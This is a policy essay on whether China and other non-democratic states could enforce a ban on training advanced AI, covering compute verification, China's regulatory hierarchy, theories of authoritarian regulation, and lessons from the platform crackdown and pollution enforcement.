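# Whether non-democratic states can enforce a ban on building advanced AI

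## What a ban on building advanced AI would have to stop, and who would enforce it

A ban on building advanced AI is a government order that forbids companies from creating AI models above some level of size or ability. Researchers who fear that such models could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have proposed such bans, usually as part of an agreement that includes the United States and China. After signing an agreement, each country would still need officials to make companies stop work they want to continue.

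Even in a non-democratic state, meaning one whose citizens cannot remove its leaders through competitive elections, that step depends on many officials. The government has no opposition party to outvote and seldom faces a court that would strike down its order, but some of those officials may have their own reasons to ignore violations. This matters most in China, because no other non-democracy has private AI companies as advanced.

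### What it takes to build a model

To train a large AI model, a company needs data (mostly text and code from the internet), engineers to write the training software, and thousands of specialised AI chips in a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The company then starts a training run, a computation that takes weeks or months on many chips and produces the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips and computing time used to train or run AI models are called compute. Engineers measure the compute used for a model in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is a company training models close to the most capable in the world.

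After the first large training run, developers train the model further on specialised material such as coding tasks, a stage called post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while the first run's share fell from 67% to 7%. Chinese companies may divide their compute differently. Still, a ban that covered only the first run would probably leave much of AI development unrestricted, including further training of the many models that anyone can already download.

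Some of these inputs would be much easier for an inspector to see than others. Data leaves little trace because companies can copy it at will, and according to Qian, Chinese and American labs mostly draw on the same internet text. An inspector could see a company's staff but couldn't tell by looking whether an engineer was improving a shopping assistant or a frontier model. The teams can also be small. Qian puts DeepSeek's headcount at the end of 2025 at a twentieth of Anthropic's. To find out what staff are working on, the authorities would have to rely on interviews and informers. Electricity use is better evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, though a large power bill could equally belong to a smelter.

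Chips are the input that officials can most easily count and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the standard argument that computing hardware, unlike other inputs to AI, is a physical good that comes through a few bottlenecks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Finding chips after they are sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers working mainly from public sources traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified buildings that house only 15% of them. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

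Even an official standing next to the chips could not immediately tell whether they were training a model or answering users' questions, since the same hardware can do both. Power draw can help distinguish them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a current probe clamped to a chip's power cables separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. A meter for the whole facility gives a less clear signal. An operator can also disguise the pattern, but in the paper's small-scale tests the disguise that worked required between 93% and 267% more compute for the same result.

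Most of this research is about what foreign inspectors could find out about a state that might be cheating. A government checking on its own companies has an easier job in one respect, because it can demand meter readings and send police into their buildings. But it still couldn't see all the compute they use. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Chinese labs get access to American chips through smuggling and foreign cloud providers. Smuggled chips are unlikely to be accurately recorded. Chinese inspectors cannot enter a data centre in another country, so they would have to put pressure on the Chinese company renting it.

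### Development rules and release rules

How much of this an official needs to see depends on what the rule forbids. A development rule governs whether or how a company may train an AI model, even if nobody ever releases it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with such a rule. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. To make these limits checkable, it would also forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

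These limits are low by industry standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, all Chinese models from 2025, each took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its more speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty would therefore be stricter than a freeze at current levels, because it would forbid Chinese companies from repeating these training runs.

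A release rule sets conditions that a model or AI service must meet before or while the public uses it. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are an example. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

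A rule on releasing AI is easier to enforce than a rule on developing it. A company that wants customers has to make its product public, so the regulator can wait until release to check it. Users, competitors and journalists will notice a chatbot that never went through the procedure. A training run can go unnoticed by anyone outside the company, and a company that breaks a development rule has no reason to come forward. China's experience is mostly with release rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around assessments before deployment and reports of incidents, and says that measures to reduce catastrophic risk throughout research and development "remain underdeveloped".

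### China's frontier developers

Scher and colleagues call the United States and China the centres of most frontier AI development, and no other non-democratic state rivals China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes two groups of Chinese developers: technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and a handful of start-ups, including DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is also a start-up. All six are private companies rather than state enterprises, but state bodies took board seats at some leading technology firms during a crackdown on the sector between 2020 and 2022, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

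Estimates of how far these companies trail the best American models range from about three to nine months. Epoch AI, using data through December 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Most newer estimates are similar. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute judged two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

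*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest estimate of the American lead, based on models whose weights anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, while the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. All these comparisons use public releases. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because American labs often keep their strongest models in-house before release, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. Overall, the American lead seems to be six or seven months, perhaps somewhat more.

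The main constraint on the Chinese companies is chips. ChinaTalk reports that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much compute, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Under a ban, a small stock of chips held by a few well-known companies should be easier to supervise than a large one. But because chips are scarce, these companies have learned to get good results from less compute, partly by training on the outputs of American models, and a limit on FLOP is least reliable against developers who are good at that.

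### How an order reaches a company

In China, an order to stop training would pass from the top leadership to the ministries, then often to provincial and city governments, and finally to the firm.

The leadership sets a general direction. At a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, in April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the State Council, China's cabinet, took up the theme in a white paper on national security, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines on how providers of AI services should handle emergencies. The committee had published its first draft in December 2024, four months before Xi spoke, so the leadership evidently also takes up ideas from lower-level bodies.

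Ministries turn a policy direction into rules, and they compete for control of that work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that writes and enforces most rules on online and AI services, took the lead during the crackdown years. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence after 2022, when growth was weak and ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were. The Carnegie Endowment infers the balance of power partly from the order in which agencies sign a regulation. Seven bodies signed the 2023 generative AI measures, with the CAC first and the planning agency second. A ban would also need agencies' signatures, and it would matter a good deal whether the planning agency, which is in charge of growth, supported it willingly or reluctantly.

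Below the ministries, China's provincial and city governments help enforce AI rules, but they have also spent years courting the industry. After the national AI plan of 2017, they built research parks and offered generous subsidies, each hoping to become a national AI hub, the Carnegie Endowment writes. Ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), and these measures show how the work of enforcement is divided. They are a mild rule on development, since they cover research as well as products.

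According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a company's own ethics committee reviews a project first and can suspend or end it. Projects on a high-risk list then go to outside experts for a second review. Enterprises that belong to the central government apply to a ministry for this review, while all others, including private frontier developers, apply to a department chosen by the provincial government. If a ban used the same process, the first body able to stop a private developer's training run would be the developer's own committee, and the second would be part of a provincial government that may well have subsidised the developer.

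### Three questions, and where to look for answers

The leadership might not adopt a ban, officials might not carry it out, or firms might not obey it. These failures might look much alike from abroad, since new models would keep appearing in each case, but they have different causes, so it helps to consider them separately. The second and third are versions of what economists call the principal–agent problem, the difficulty a superior has in getting orders carried out when subordinates know more and want different things. The failures also depend on one another, because leaders who expect officials to ignore a ban have less reason to announce it.

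As far as the public record shows, no non-democratic state has ordered its companies to stop building advanced AI. Hajdari (2026) wrote in July, in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, that Beijing had "so far shown no sign" of wanting to slow down. Whether such a state could enforce a ban therefore has to be judged from theory and from cases that resemble a ban in some respects.

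Political scientists and economists have theories of why unelected rulers turn against a profitable industry and when their subordinates comply. China's campaign against pollution has produced field experiments and monitoring data, the most rigorous evidence on how local officials and firms respond to pressure, although smokestacks are easier to monitor than servers. China's bans on private tutoring and limits on children's gaming show the leadership acting against large private businesses, but customers could easily see what those businesses were doing. Bitcoin mining and gene editing are closer to AI in the way that matters most here, because both are technical work that people can do out of sight, and Bitcoin miners also run warehouses full of chips. Evidence from other non-democracies, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Iran and the Gulf states, helps separate what is specific to China from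 what such governments have in common. The only evidence on AI itself is the record of the rules China already enforces on its AI companies and what officials and experts have said about a halt.

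## Why rulers without elections restrict a profitable industry

Officials can enforce a ban only if the leadership wants one. Leaders who never face an election still have good reasons to leave a profitable industry alone, because it pays taxes, creates jobs and may enrich their allies. China's leaders nevertheless cracked down on the country's most successful private companies, the internet platforms, in late 2020. They began with Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, and kept pressure on the whole sector for about eighteen months before easing off.

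Three older theories apply to such a decision, and the crackdown prompted a fourth. They differ on what a ruler wants to protect and how much a ruler knows, so they lead to different predictions about when a restriction will come and how long it will last.

### What an industry is worth to a ruler

Selectorate theory, as described in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), defines two groups with power over a leader. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, such as party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods (such as a state-granted monopoly or the chance to take bribes), which go only to supporters, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

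Whether public goods or private payments buy more support depends on the size of the leader's coalition. Suppose the leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. Dividing the money among a coalition of 10 would give each supporter $100, so they would prefer the cash. In a coalition of 100, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters in a coalition of 50. Supporters in a small coalition also have a strong reason to stay loyal, because a challenger they help into power may drop them. Their chance of a place in the new coalition is only its size divided by the size of the selectorate.

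This implies that a ruler will protect companies whose profits reach the coalition and restrict them mainly when the money goes elsewhere or to a rival, with little regard for harm to the public. Chinese internet platforms before 2020 fit the prediction about protection. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) how people with family ties to senior leaders bought early stakes in internet companies, which made regulators reluctant to act against the companies.

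The halt to Ant's stock market listing is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to Zhang, a government investigation found that Ant's investors included well-connected members of the political elite, the national pension fund and several large state banks. All of them stood to gain from the listing. The halt fits the theory if the well-connected investors were rivals of the leadership, but not if they were supporters.

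The theory cannot distinguish these cases. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, object that it gives everyone in the selectorate the same preferences, so only the coalition's size matters, not its membership. They also argue that it implies all communist countries should look like North Korea, yet China and Vietnam have combined repression with fast growth. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises the further problem that the theory's basic terms are doubtful in countries where formal rules of succession are missing or have no practical effect.

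The economist Mancur Olson argues that the ruler has a wider, though equally selfish, interest in the whole country's output. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares bandits who roam with bandits who settle. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a bandit who controls a territory and expects to stay earns more by taking a regular share and protecting the people who produce the wealth. Because such a ruler collects a cut of all income, the ruler's takings rise and fall with the country's output, which Olson calls an encompassing interest.

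Olson's arithmetic also applies to bans, though he did not write about them. Suppose the ruler collects a third of all income, including $30 billion from an industry that earns $90 billion. If that industry also destroys $120 billion of income elsewhere, through bad loans or monopoly prices, the ruler loses $40 billion in other taxes and would gain $10 billion by closing it. Olson's ruler would therefore restrict an industry that destroys more income than it earns, whoever owns it.

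Whether a ruler gains financially from restricting a harmful industry depends on how long they expect to stay in power. A ruler who expects to lose power within a year has no financial reason to prevent damage that is five years away. Rulers also want things other than revenue, and Olson mentions military power, international prestige and more territory. They can weigh an industry's harm against its income only if someone reports both accurately.

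### Why regulators waited

In China that someone is usually an official with interests of their own. In 1988 the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg called the result fragmented authoritarianism. *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) explains that authority below the very top of the Chinese system is split among bodies that cannot give one another orders. A decision that affects several of them needs the agreement of each, so they bargain, and each has something close to a veto. The reforms of the 1980s encouraged this bargaining. Ministries and local governments found money outside the central budget, and leaders largely stopped punishing officials whose proposals had lost, so officials argued harder for their own.

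On this model, restrictions should arrive late and weakened, because some agency nearly always benefits from the industry. China's early platform rules seem to fit this pattern. The E-Commerce Law took five years, and Zhang reports that after heavy lobbying by internet companies, the final text dropped or diluted many of the stricter duties on platforms. An early version of the ride-hailing rules would have required companies to sign labour contracts with their drivers, but the final version allowed other kinds of agreement.

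Two financial agencies took opposing approaches to Ant. The central bank, which would have to rescue any large bank that failed, had been drafting tighter rules for financial technology companies since 2018. The securities regulator fast-tracked Ant's listing because it would boost a new Chinese market for technology shares.

The model has the least evidence about officials of ministerial rank and above, the level that matters most for a ban. Lieberthal and Lampton acknowledge that it rests overwhelmingly on research in economic agencies, and that no foreign scholar had systematic access to anyone at that level. The model also describes the China of the 1980s. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* finds a more coherent state under Xi Jinping, although it studies foreign policy. China's Cyber Security Law also suggests a more coherent state. It took about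 a year to draft, and scholars whom Zhang cites attribute the speed to the leadership, which saw internet security as a matter of national security and asked for a short process.

Zhang's own explanation for the delay puts more weight on the chain of command. She calls it the dynamic pyramid model and sets it out fully in her book *High Wire* (2024). Its three parts are hierarchy, volatility and fragility, and each helps produce the next.

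Hierarchy refers to who answers to whom. The leaders are at the top, which in practice means Xi, as Zhang says in *China's Tech Tightrope*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Below them come the regulators, then the companies, then the public who use the platforms or work for them. Regulators' careers depend on the people above them, so they watch for signs of what the leaders want. From 2015 the leaders signalled that they wanted growth. That year the State Council launched "Internet Plus", a programme to spread digital technology through the economy, and in its annual reports from 2018 to 2020 it called for a tolerant and cautious approach to platforms. An official who acted against Alibaba would have been working against a national priority. Xi's anti-corruption campaign had also made officials wary of any new initiative, since a mistake could end a career.

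Senior leaders were therefore slow to learn of problems. Censorship muted complaints from customers and drivers, and companies hired former officials and funded academics who could argue their case. Alibaba had been pressing merchants since 2015 to choose between its platform and its rivals'. Its competitor JD.com complained to the antitrust authority, which did not open an antitrust investigation until late 2020. Until then, officials relied on other laws with fines so low that companies treated them as a business expense.

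Some of the leniency was probably deliberate. China Focus' *Click Click Boom w/ Lizhi Liu* presents the work of the researcher Lizhi Liu, who calls it "strategic nonregulation". Online shopping helped China rely less on investment and exports and more on consumers, and Zhang notes that the central bank at first supported Alibaba's money market fund because it pressured the old banking system to change. But even leaders who had chosen to be lenient relied on others to tell them when to stop.

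### How a speech became a campaign

This leads to volatility, the second part of Zhang's model. Problems that nobody reports keep growing, so they are large by the time the leaders hear of them. The leaders then demand action, and officials who had been afraid to act start to worry about looking slow. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Chinese regulators tend to do either very little or too much.

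Online lending had already gone through one such swing. Between 2011 and 2015 the number of websites matching private lenders with borrowers rose from 50 to 2,595, and it was unclear which agency was in charge of them. Then one of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud. More than 900,000 people lost almost 50 billion yuan, and investors protested in 34 cities. Regulators brought in comprehensive rules in 2016 and by late 2020 had all but closed the industry.

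Ant was far bigger, with investors valuing it at about $320 billion, more than the American bank JP Morgan. Almost 90% of its revenue came from financial services, but it presented itself as a technology company, which helped it avoid banking rules. Ant's filing showed that banks supplied almost 98% of the money it lent, so the banks would take most of the losses if borrowers failed to pay.

On 24 October 2020, days before the listing, Alibaba's founder Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai attacking China's financial regulation. He accused state banks of thinking like pawn shops and likened the Basel Accords, the international agreements on banking regulation, to a club for the elderly. According to Zhang, the speech infuriated senior leaders, and regulators who had kept their concerns to themselves now raised them with the top leadership. On 31 October a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He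 decided that similar financial businesses should face similar rules. The Shanghai exchange halted the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin. In December the Politburo declared it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and stop the excessive expansion of capital.

Other agencies now knew what the leadership wanted. On 24 December the antitrust authority announced in a single sentence on its website that it was investigating Alibaba. The company's shares fell more than 13% the next day, a loss of over $100 billion. In April the authority fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, a Chinese record, and the shares rose 7% because investors had expected worse. A later fine for the food-delivery company Meituan brought the total for the two cases to $3.3 billion.

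The data cases began with Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. The CAC, the internet regulator, had asked it to delay its New York listing until it had dealt with data security. Didi listed anyway, and two days later, in July 2021, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review. The share price dropped by more than 10%. Zhang considers the review's legal basis dubious, because the procedure existed to check whether a company was buying insecure equipment. Chinese media meanwhile accused Didi of handing sensitive data to the United States, and the CAC then issued a series of strict data rules for the whole industry.

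### The cost, and the easing

Zhang calls the results of such campaigns fragile, meaning that they set off a backlash and side effects that can defeat their purpose. Volatility leads to fragility because investors sell at the first sign of trouble. They cannot tell where a campaign will end, and no court is likely to stop an agency that goes too far. *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with Zhang in The Strategist, gives the total loss of market value as more than $1 trillion. She said Alibaba alone lost over three-quarters of its value during the crackdown. Covid lockdowns and an economic slowdown also contributed to these losses, so the sudden falls after each announcement are better evidence of the campaign's effect.

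The campaign also missed some of its goals. Zhang thinks it left the largest platforms more entrenched. She at first expected it to move money from shopping apps into the advanced technology that China needed to compete with the United States. Some money did move, but the companies best placed to compete had shrunk just as their American rivals were growing on the AI boom, and she now thinks the crackdown probably widened the gap.

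By early 2022 the leadership was clearly signalling that it wanted to ease off. In Zhang's model, easing off leads to the next round of intervention, because officials become lenient again and problems build up. Yan's (2025) review of *High Wire* describes a vicious cycle in which each intervention creates the conditions for the next. Yeo's review emphasises a different mechanism, in which the state uses the loss of market confidence to justify intervening further.

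Authorities have since put pressure on the platforms again, this time to restrain cut-throat competition. According to an opinion article from Caixin Global (2026), authorities have been testing a list of 49 prohibited practices in the hotel and restaurant trades since October 2025.

### Which theory explains the timing

People had complained about the platforms for years before October 2020, so a theory of the crackdown has to explain both why the government waited so long and why it then acted abruptly. Selectorate theory explains the wait, since influential people owned shares in the platforms. It could explain the abrupt action only if the leader's coalition had changed or the investors were outside it. There was speculation about factional conflict at the time, but little public evidence of it.

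Under Olson's theory, leaders had good reason to worry about Ant, because its lending could have damaged the whole economy. But a ruler weighing harm against income should have tightened the rules gradually as the platforms grew. It is also hard to explain why a ruler protecting revenue would incur such a huge cost, unless the leadership badly misjudged how investors would react. Fragmented authoritarianism explains why rules were diluted for years, but not why the listing was halted only ten days after Ma's speech. By then the decision had passed to the top leadership, and the model describes bargaining only below that level.

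Only Zhang's model predicts the whole sequence of delay, sudden severity and retreat, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because she developed the model to explain this case. The model doesn't predict which complaint will finally reach the leaders or when, and a theory that predicts a crisis sooner or later is difficult to prove wrong. Zhang argues that it also fits other policies, including the crackdown on private tutoring and the country's response to Covid, which went from suppressed warnings to severe lockdowns and then to a sudden reopening. Those cases add some support, though she also chose them after the fact.

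The model may also account too little for what the leader wants. Yan finds Zhang rather diplomatic about Xi's role in masterminding the crackdown. Zhang does describe the government's priorities shifting gradually from growth towards nationalism and social stability, and a leader whose priorities have changed can act without an information crisis. I read her evidence as pointing to several causes together. Priorities had been shifting, the central bank had its case ready, and Ma's speech got that case a hearing.

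The halt was also preventive. Ant had not collapsed when the authorities stopped it, so China's leaders do not always wait for a disaster at a company before restricting it. But they had seen similar disasters at other companies. Ezubao's victims had protested in the streets, and the troubles of two large conglomerates, Anbang and HNA, had already led the leadership to tighten its control of finance. The warnings also came from a powerful agency that would have had to pay for the next failure.

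### A restriction the leader can lift

The crackdown ended without a vote or court ruling. The leadership changed its signals and officials followed, as they had when it began. A government that can halt the world's largest share sale in ten days can drop a restriction as quickly if the effects become uncomfortable.

Olson argued that an autocrat gains by promising never to confiscate property, because people who believe the promise will invest more. But an autocrat can overrule any judge, so nobody can enforce the promise, and people don't fully believe it. An autocrat's promise to keep a ban in force has the same weakness. Democracies repeal laws too, but a government there usually has to get the repeal through a legislature, in public, and opponents can challenge it in court.

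A ban on building advanced AI would be especially vulnerable to reversal. Share prices would soon fall, engineers would leave and foreign models would pull ahead, while nobody could observe the ban's main benefit, a catastrophe that never happened. AI companies would know this. If they expected the ban to last eighteen months, they would have good reason to keep their chips and research teams together and wait. A foreign government that had signed an agreement with China would also doubt that the ban would last, and would want continuous monitoring instead of relying on the leadership's word.

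Some measures from the platform crackdown remained after it ended. State-backed funds and companies acquired small "golden shares" in the platforms' important subsidiaries, giving the government more say over content and business decisions. The antitrust agency gained higher status, and the legislature revised the Anti-Monopoly Law. These measures probably survived because they give officials lasting power without slowing growth much. A system for monitoring data centres might last for the same reasons, but a halt on training would be much more expensive to maintain.

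### Why AI is a harder case than shopping apps

China's leaders found consumer platforms useful, but they regard AI as strategic. Sinica's *The Platform State*, a 2026 podcast interview with Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang, notes that the latest five-year plan puts AI among the technologies central to China's economic future. The state invests in AI companies, buys their products and has supplied them with data. A national AI fund holds a small stake with voting rights in DeepSeek. When the government has intervened forcefully, it has often done so to keep AI in the country. It forced the reversal of the AI company Manus's sale to Meta, and it has barred some leading researchers from travelling abroad.

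Low profits would not make AI companies easier to restrict. Zhang and Yang compare the Chinese state to a company that runs a platform. In their account, the state lets private firms compete until they earn almost nothing, because the whole economy gains cheap products and faster learning. This is close to Olson's idea of an encompassing interest. A leadership that thinks this way could accept the ruin of a start-up such as Moonshot fairly calmly, but would find it much harder to give up the benefits AI might bring to every other industry and to national power.

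The same interest could favour a ban if the leaders believed that advanced AI might kill everyone, because a ruler with a stake in the whole economy would then lose all of it. Selectorate theory supports a similar conclusion, although it usually predicts that leaders with small coalitions will neglect public goods. In the $1,000 example, even a coalition of 10 prefers the public good once it is worth more than $100 to each member, and supporters presumably value their own lives above their share of an industry's profits. But a ban in China alone would not protect them from a dangerous American model, so the argument is much stronger for a joint halt than for a unilateral one.

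The decision then depends on what the leaders believe, and the hierarchy that delayed action on the platforms could delay action on AI too. Companies and the local governments that subsidise them have reasons to play down the danger, and officials have little to gain by contradicting a national priority. In *High Wire*, Zhang predicted that Chinese AI regulation would stay lax until something very bad happened. Two years later she still described the government's approach to generative AI as a light touch, so the first half of her prediction has held so far. Yeo is more doubtful that this light touch will last, because the CAC strictly controls online content and Xi considers cybersecurity essential to national security.

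The Cyber Security Law and the Ant case suggest how a restriction could come before a disaster. Leaders already saw a threat to national security when they adopted the Cyber Security Law. In the Ant case, the central bank had pressed its case for two years and would have borne the consequences of a banking crisis if it had been ignored. It is hard to name a Chinese agency that would bear the consequences of an AI catastrophe in the same way and also has the standing to tell Xi that an industry he is counting on should stop.

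## Why officials and firms obey or ignore a restriction

If China's leaders ordered AI companies to stop training large models, each company would have to decide whether to obey, and provincial and city officials would have to decide how hard to press companies to comply. A company would have little to fear from disobeying if local officials did not intend to enforce the order.

The principal–agent problem therefore arises at least twice, between the leaders and local officials and between those officials and the company. Each time, the subordinate can do less than the superior wants and report no problems.

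### Two linked calculations

A firm gains something by breaking a rule (G) and loses something if officials punish it (L). They will punish it only if they detect the violation, with probability d, and then choose to act, with probability e. A firm that cares only about money complies when

d × e × L > G

A local official makes a similar calculation. Enforcing the rule means giving up tax revenue, jobs and whatever favours the firm provides, which together are worth R to the official. Shirking is dangerous only if superiors find out, with probability s, and impose a sanction that costs the official S. The official enforces the rule when

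s × S > R

The official's choice then determines e in the firm's calculation. Suppose a firm would gain 1 billion yuan by violating a rule and lose 20 billion if punished, and officials detect half of all violations. If officials act on 5% of the violations they detect, the firm's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 billion, or 0.5 billion yuan, so it violates the rule. If they act on 20%, the expected loss is 2 billion and the firm complies. The break-even point is 10%. Only the officials' behaviour differs between the two cases. At 5%, even perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 1 billion yuan, which is no more than the firm gains.

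Managers rarely calculate this precisely, but they respond to the same things. Political scientist Denise van der Kamp's dissertation on Chinese pollution control, *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2017), draws on about ninety interviews with officials, factory owners and others. One factory owner worried little about emission standards because inspections were cursory, but secretly paid a considerable sum for an environmental permit because the factory could not operate without one.

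A frontier AI developer could gain much more from breaking the rule than in the example. If it stood to gain 15 billion yuan, it would break the rule even if officials acted on every case they detected, because its expected loss could not exceed 10 billion. Heavier fines would help only up to a point, since a start-up cannot lose more than it is worth. Beyond that, the state would have to threaten the people who run the company, for instance with prison.

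### Why officials look away

Some of the failures in China's pollution control were failures to detect emissions. Officials told van der Kamp about factories that built extra pipes beyond the reach of the monitors or rigged the monitors. In 2017 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that 3,100 of 8,500 factories under investigation had tampered with their monitoring equipment. One porcelain maker had tampered so heavily that its data showed negative emissions of sulphur dioxide. A company with a meter on its data centre would have similar reasons to tamper with the meter.

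In other cases the authorities knew what was happening. One county had sentenced a company for dumping chemical waste near homes, but months later the company was still dumping it there. Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, found the same problem on a larger scale. From 2013 the environment ministry had automatic monitors installed at major polluters, which gave it nearly complete data on their emissions. Yet the more a firm contributed to its city's industrial output, the more often it broke the standards. The published version, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), adds that these influential firms faced fewer penalties. In the formula, d was high for these firms but e was low.

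Local officials had good reasons to be lenient. Their promotions and bonuses depended heavily on economic growth, which also gave them more opportunities to enrich themselves. A city's environmental bureau got its money from the city government, which wanted its biggest employers left alone. Some bureaus were so short of funds that they benefited when firms kept polluting and paying fines, as Shen and colleagues explain. Provincial bureaus supervised the city bureaus, but they too had an interest in local growth and could choose what to do with the reports they received.

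The central government's usual remedy is the target responsibility system, which rewards or punishes local officials according to their results. Since 2006 it has included binding pollution-reduction targets. Targets raise S, the sanction for failure, but do little to raise s, the chance of exposure, because officials report many of the results themselves. Zhou and colleagues (2013), cited by van der Kamp, found that county, city and provincial environmental officials negotiated their figures with one another before sending them to Beijing, so that no city would stand out as a failure.

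A severe enough threat makes officials act, though not always sensibly. In 2010, after Premier Wen Jiabao threatened to fire officials who missed their emissions targets, those in Anping county cut power to heavy energy users, including traffic lights and hospitals.

### Closing factories to control officials

In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong province, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production, including factories that regulators had verified as compliant. Officials cut the power to an entire industrial park at midnight, and at one glass factory 2,000 tons of molten glass and tin flooded a furnace and ruined it. Over the following weeks the city told another 412 factories to produce less.

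After several months, a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift the closures. A senior local official estimated that they had led to the loss of 60,000 jobs and 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in loan defaults. Between January and May, the concentration of fine particles in the air fell by 25%, although the air in northern China usually improves after winter.

Van der Kamp calls this approach blunt force regulation, which means closing firms whether or not they broke the rules. In a 2023 book, also titled *Clean Air at What Cost?*, Van der Kamp argues that leaders use it mainly to control their own officials.

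According to this argument, targets fail because they let local officials decide which firms to inspect and punish, and officials use that freedom to protect the firms they depend on. Leaders in Beijing cannot check thousands of such decisions, but they can take them away by ordering officials to close every firm in a category or on a list.

Leaders can verify that a factory is closed much more easily than they can verify that it is running cleanly. If a whole industrial district should be idle, a single operating factory shows that officials disobeyed. Emissions also fall at once, so one check on the city's air may be enough to show whether officials obeyed. In the formula, s rises towards certainty. Officials also lose the excuse that they could not prove which firm was guilty, because the order applies to every firm.

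Between 2010 and 2015, China's central government ordered closures to cut capacity in 11 polluting industries. The orders covered 269 of the country's 287 prefecture-level cities and 1.2 billion tons of industrial capacity. Van der Kamp compared them with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide. Where the forced cuts were one standard deviation larger, pollution fell by 0.13 standard deviations more. Fines and other penalties had no statistically significant effect. The comparison may favour closures, because the data on penalties were provincial and so a poor guide to what happened in a particular city.

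### Why a powerful state needs such crude methods

Van der Kamp sees the closures as a sign of weakness as well as strength, though some foreign observers saw them as proof of authoritarian efficiency. Only a strong state can shut down hundreds of profitable factories and contain the anger of their owners and workers. But it would not need to do so if its officials applied steady pressure to polluters.

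The sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between two kinds of power helps explain why officials and firms obey or ignore a restriction. Despotic power is a ruler's freedom to act without negotiating with society, while infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout a territory. China's leaders have a great deal of despotic power, and they stopped Ant's share sale with an order to one stock exchange. Infrastructural power depends on other people's cooperation and can vary from one policy to the next.

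In an interview also titled *Clean Air at What Cost?*, Goron asked van der Kamp where this kind of power comes from. She replied that China's leaders had found it easy to get their way when local officials and firms wanted growth as much as they did. Once the leaders began demanding clean air at the expense of powerful industries, incentives and resources were no longer enough. A ban on AI training would be a similar change of direction, since leaders have for years encouraged provinces and companies to build the industry. Van der Kamp added that leaders might persuade officials to want the new policy too, but that power based on shared interests tends not to last.

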